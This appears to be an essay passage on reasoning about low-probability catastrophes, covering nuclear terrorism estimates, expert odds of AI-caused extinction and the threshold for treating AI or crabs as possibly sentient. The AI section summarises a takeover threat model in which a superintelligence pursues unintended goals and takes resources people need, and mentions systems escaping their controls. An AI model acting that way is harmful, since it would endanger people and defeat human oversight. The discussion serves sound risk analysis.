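Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, makes the strongest case for this way of thinking, although he was answering the political scientist John Mueller, not defending Cheney. A nuclear explosion near Times Square at noon would kill half a million people. With consequences like that, Allison says, the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance is "relatively insignificant" when deciding how to respond. He notes that Cold War policymakers thought nuclear war unlikely but did everything feasible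 to prevent it.

Whether he is right depends on the response. Locking up the world's highly enriched uranium kills nobody, so preventing even 5,000 expected deaths would justify a large budget for it. Raising the probability from 1% to 20% increases the expected deaths to 100,000, which strengthens the case but doesn't change the decision. It does change the decision about the war that kills 20,000 people, because at 1% the war would kill more people than it could be expected to save. A defender of Cheney could therefore say that a 1% lead about al-Qaeda and nuclear scientists deserved an all-out investigation, since the burden of investigating is small compared with the harm of missing a bomb. That is a good reason to follow up the campfire meeting, but it doesn't justify skipping the analysis.

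Allison also argued about the odds, and here his opponents could answer him.

| Estimate | Chance of a nuclear terrorist attack |
|---|---|
| Mueller | Worse than one in a million that an attempt succeeds |
| Matthew Bunn's model | 29% over ten years |
| Security experts polled for Senator Richard Lugar | 29% over ten years, on average |
| Allison (2004) | Over 50% within ten years, if governments did no more than they were doing |
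| Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb | 20% a year, counting American and European cities |

Mueller listed 20 steps that terrorists would have to complete. Allison replied that some were unnecessary and that terrorists would have completed others before trying to get the uranium. Mueller also assumed that the owners would notice a theft, but in 18 known cases involving uranium or plutonium, nobody had reported the seized material missing. People have the same dispute about how to count the steps in plans to prevent a catastrophe.

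In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) report expert estimates of the annual risk ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. The upper figure appears to be a mistake, since Allison's 50% estimate covered a decade, which is about 7% a year. But Garwin's estimate of 20% a year is 600 million times the lowest. Downes and Hobbs conclude that such numbers mislead people, and that the models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree.

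No nuclear terrorist attack took place in the decade after Garwin testified in 2007. If his 20% estimate had applied independently to each year, the chance of a decade without an attack was about 11%, so the outcome counts against his estimate without refuting it. It is weaker evidence about Allison's forecast, which assumed that governments would do nothing new, because they spent billions of dollars on nuclear security. Allison makes the same point about President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Allison credits the warning with helping to bring about the treaty that kept the number down.

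### Extinction from AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who disagreed widely about the odds could sign it, and critics had no figure to attack. That month Elon Musk said that the chance of AI annihilating humanity was small but not zero.

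Calling a risk "not zero" is too weak to support any argument, because the chance that a malaria vaccine will wipe out humanity isn't zero either. Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, suggests a better test, asking engineers how likely their technology is to wipe out humanity. People who work on vaccines or electric aeroplanes would find the question ridiculous, but many people who work on AI answer it with a number.

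Those numbers have varied widely since the statement. In a survey later in 2023, AI researchers' median answer to one version of the question was 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave a range in December 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure in September 2025. That month Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. Brennan's guess and the Anthropic engineer's estimate from September 2026 are lower than the book's.

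| | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers | 5% | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going very badly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Everyone dying, *if* someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods |
| The Anthropic engineer | Over 10% | AI killing everyone within a decade |
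| Brennan | About 1% | Extinction within ten years |

The figures do not all estimate the same probability. Someone could give the book's conditional claim a 95% probability and think there is a 50% chance that anyone builds such a machine, which makes the overall risk from it 47.5%. An advocate who quotes the 95% without the condition would double that person's estimate of the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger is likely, following Yudkowsky's old advice. In their account, developers grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the systems perform well, and nobody can read the resulting goals from those numbers. They expect a superintelligence to want things its makers never intended, to take the resources people need to live, and to leave no chance for a second attempt. A critic can dispute any of these steps. One of Brennan's readers argued that the infrastructure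 AI depends on would fail long before the AI had killed the last human.

Doctorow and Defector both called the case for worrying about AI risk Pascalian in 2026. That objection is reasonable when advocates say only that the probability of catastrophe is "not zero", but critics would do better to ask for the evidence when advocates put it at 10% or more, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

Brennan's recommendations resemble the one per cent doctrine. Brennan says that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction justifies heavy regulation, and wants to make it illegal to deploy an advanced AI unless its developers can verify that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, much as the White House put it on Iraq. Developers have a better chance of meeting it because they can inspect and test their own systems. Delaying a product is also a far milder response than starting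 a war. But Sunstein's question about the downsides of precaution still applies. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which considers risks that nobody can assign a probability to, possibly including those from AI, warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate large benefits or "miracles". For example, if a delayed AI would have found a cure for a common cancer, some people would die waiting for it.

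Governments responded to the warnings. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test it. The warnings came soon after the release of ChatGPT, which had alarmed officials for other reasons too, so nobody can say how much the talk of extinction contributed to these decisions.

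### Beings that may be sentient

An advocate for beings that may be sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pain or pleasure, faces a different kind of doubt. The beings already exist or soon will, but it is uncertain whether they can feel anything and so be harmed.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks people should give some moral weight to any being with a low but non-negligible chance of being sentient. In a 2023 paper on AI, he and Robert Long proposed, for the sake of argument, that a chance of one in 1,000 is enough. For each feature that might be necessary for consciousness, such as a living body, they estimated the chance that it is necessary and the chance that AI systems would have it by 2030. They concluded that some systems would pass the threshold.

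This estimate is sensitive to its inputs because it multiplies several guesses. Suppose there are six such features, and an AI has a 40% chance of not failing on each, given that it has not failed on the others. It then has about a 0.4% chance of being conscious, four times the threshold. At 30% each, the chance is about 0.07%, which is below the threshold.

The interests of a being above the threshold can still count for less than a person's. They can be discounted by the chance that the being has any, so that 1,000 beings with a one-in-1,000 chance each count as one in expectation. But a company might run billions of copies of a program, and their total could outweigh a great many people, as it did in the dispute over insects.

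In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch uses more than a probability estimate to decide which beings count as "sentience candidates". The evidence must support a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and people must know enough about the being to work out what might harm it and how to protect it. A being that doesn't meet both conditions can still be a research priority. Birch would let panels of ordinary citizens choose proportionate precautions.

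Birch had already helped to apply this kind of reasoning to crabs and octopuses. In 2021 he led a review for the British government that drew on more than 300 studies and judged the animals against eight criteria. One was whether an animal weighs a threat of injury against other things it wants. In experiments by the biologist Robert Elwood, hermit crabs that received small electric shocks were less willing to abandon a good shell than a poor one, which is hard to explain as a simple reflex. Anyone who thought the evidence weak could point to the criterion an animal failed. The following year, Parliament included crabs, lobsters and octopuses in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act.

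Sebo and Birch differ less than their thresholds suggest. Sebo and Long also wanted the one-in-1,000 chance to reflect the available evidence, and in 2024 both Sebo and Birch backed a declaration that it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness in an animal. They could still disagree about a chatbot. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing about pain, so it can produce a convincing complaint whether or not it feels anything, and Birch does not count the complaint as evidence. A campaigner who has only the complaint to go on has no case by Birch's standard, but she may have one by Sebo's if the list of features gives the chatbot a one-in-500 chance of being sentient.

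A developer might take a precaution on either view if the burden is small enough. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status.

### What could have changed the estimates

Astronomers cut their estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth by a factor of almost 800 in six days, without having to settle a dispute first. NASA and ESA could check each other's figures, and both had said in advance that more observations would probably either rule out a collision or make one seem more likely.

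Cheney's doctrine called for the same response to any chance between 1% and 100%, so most of what analysts could realistically learn made no difference. Evidence could end an alarm only by showing that the chance was below 1%, as it would have if the CIA had established that the scientists gave al-Qaeda nothing. Allison's estimate was easier to correct, through arguments like his exchange with Mueller about missing uranium.

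Evidence can change an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but it can't refute a claim that the chance is "non-zero", because it can't prove that the chance is zero. People who hold the 10% estimate should lower it if developers repeatedly and correctly predict how more capable systems will behave, and raise it if systems keep escaping their controls. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to test in advance, because its authors do not expect success with weaker systems to carry over to a superintelligence. To make it testable, they would have to say which results short of building one would make them less certain.

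Experiments can also raise or lower an estimate of how likely crabs are to feel pain, though no instrument detects pain directly. Two people could accept every result about the hermit crabs and still disagree about whether a crab feels anything. For chatbots, they may not even agree on which experiments to run.

The astronomers had advantages that the other advocates could not have gained by being more candid. An asteroid follows known laws of motion, and warning people about it does not alter its path. Terrorists change their plans when governments tighten security, and AI developers may build safer systems if warnings frighten them. If the disaster then does not happen, the people who warned of it will say the warning worked, and their critics will say there was never any danger.
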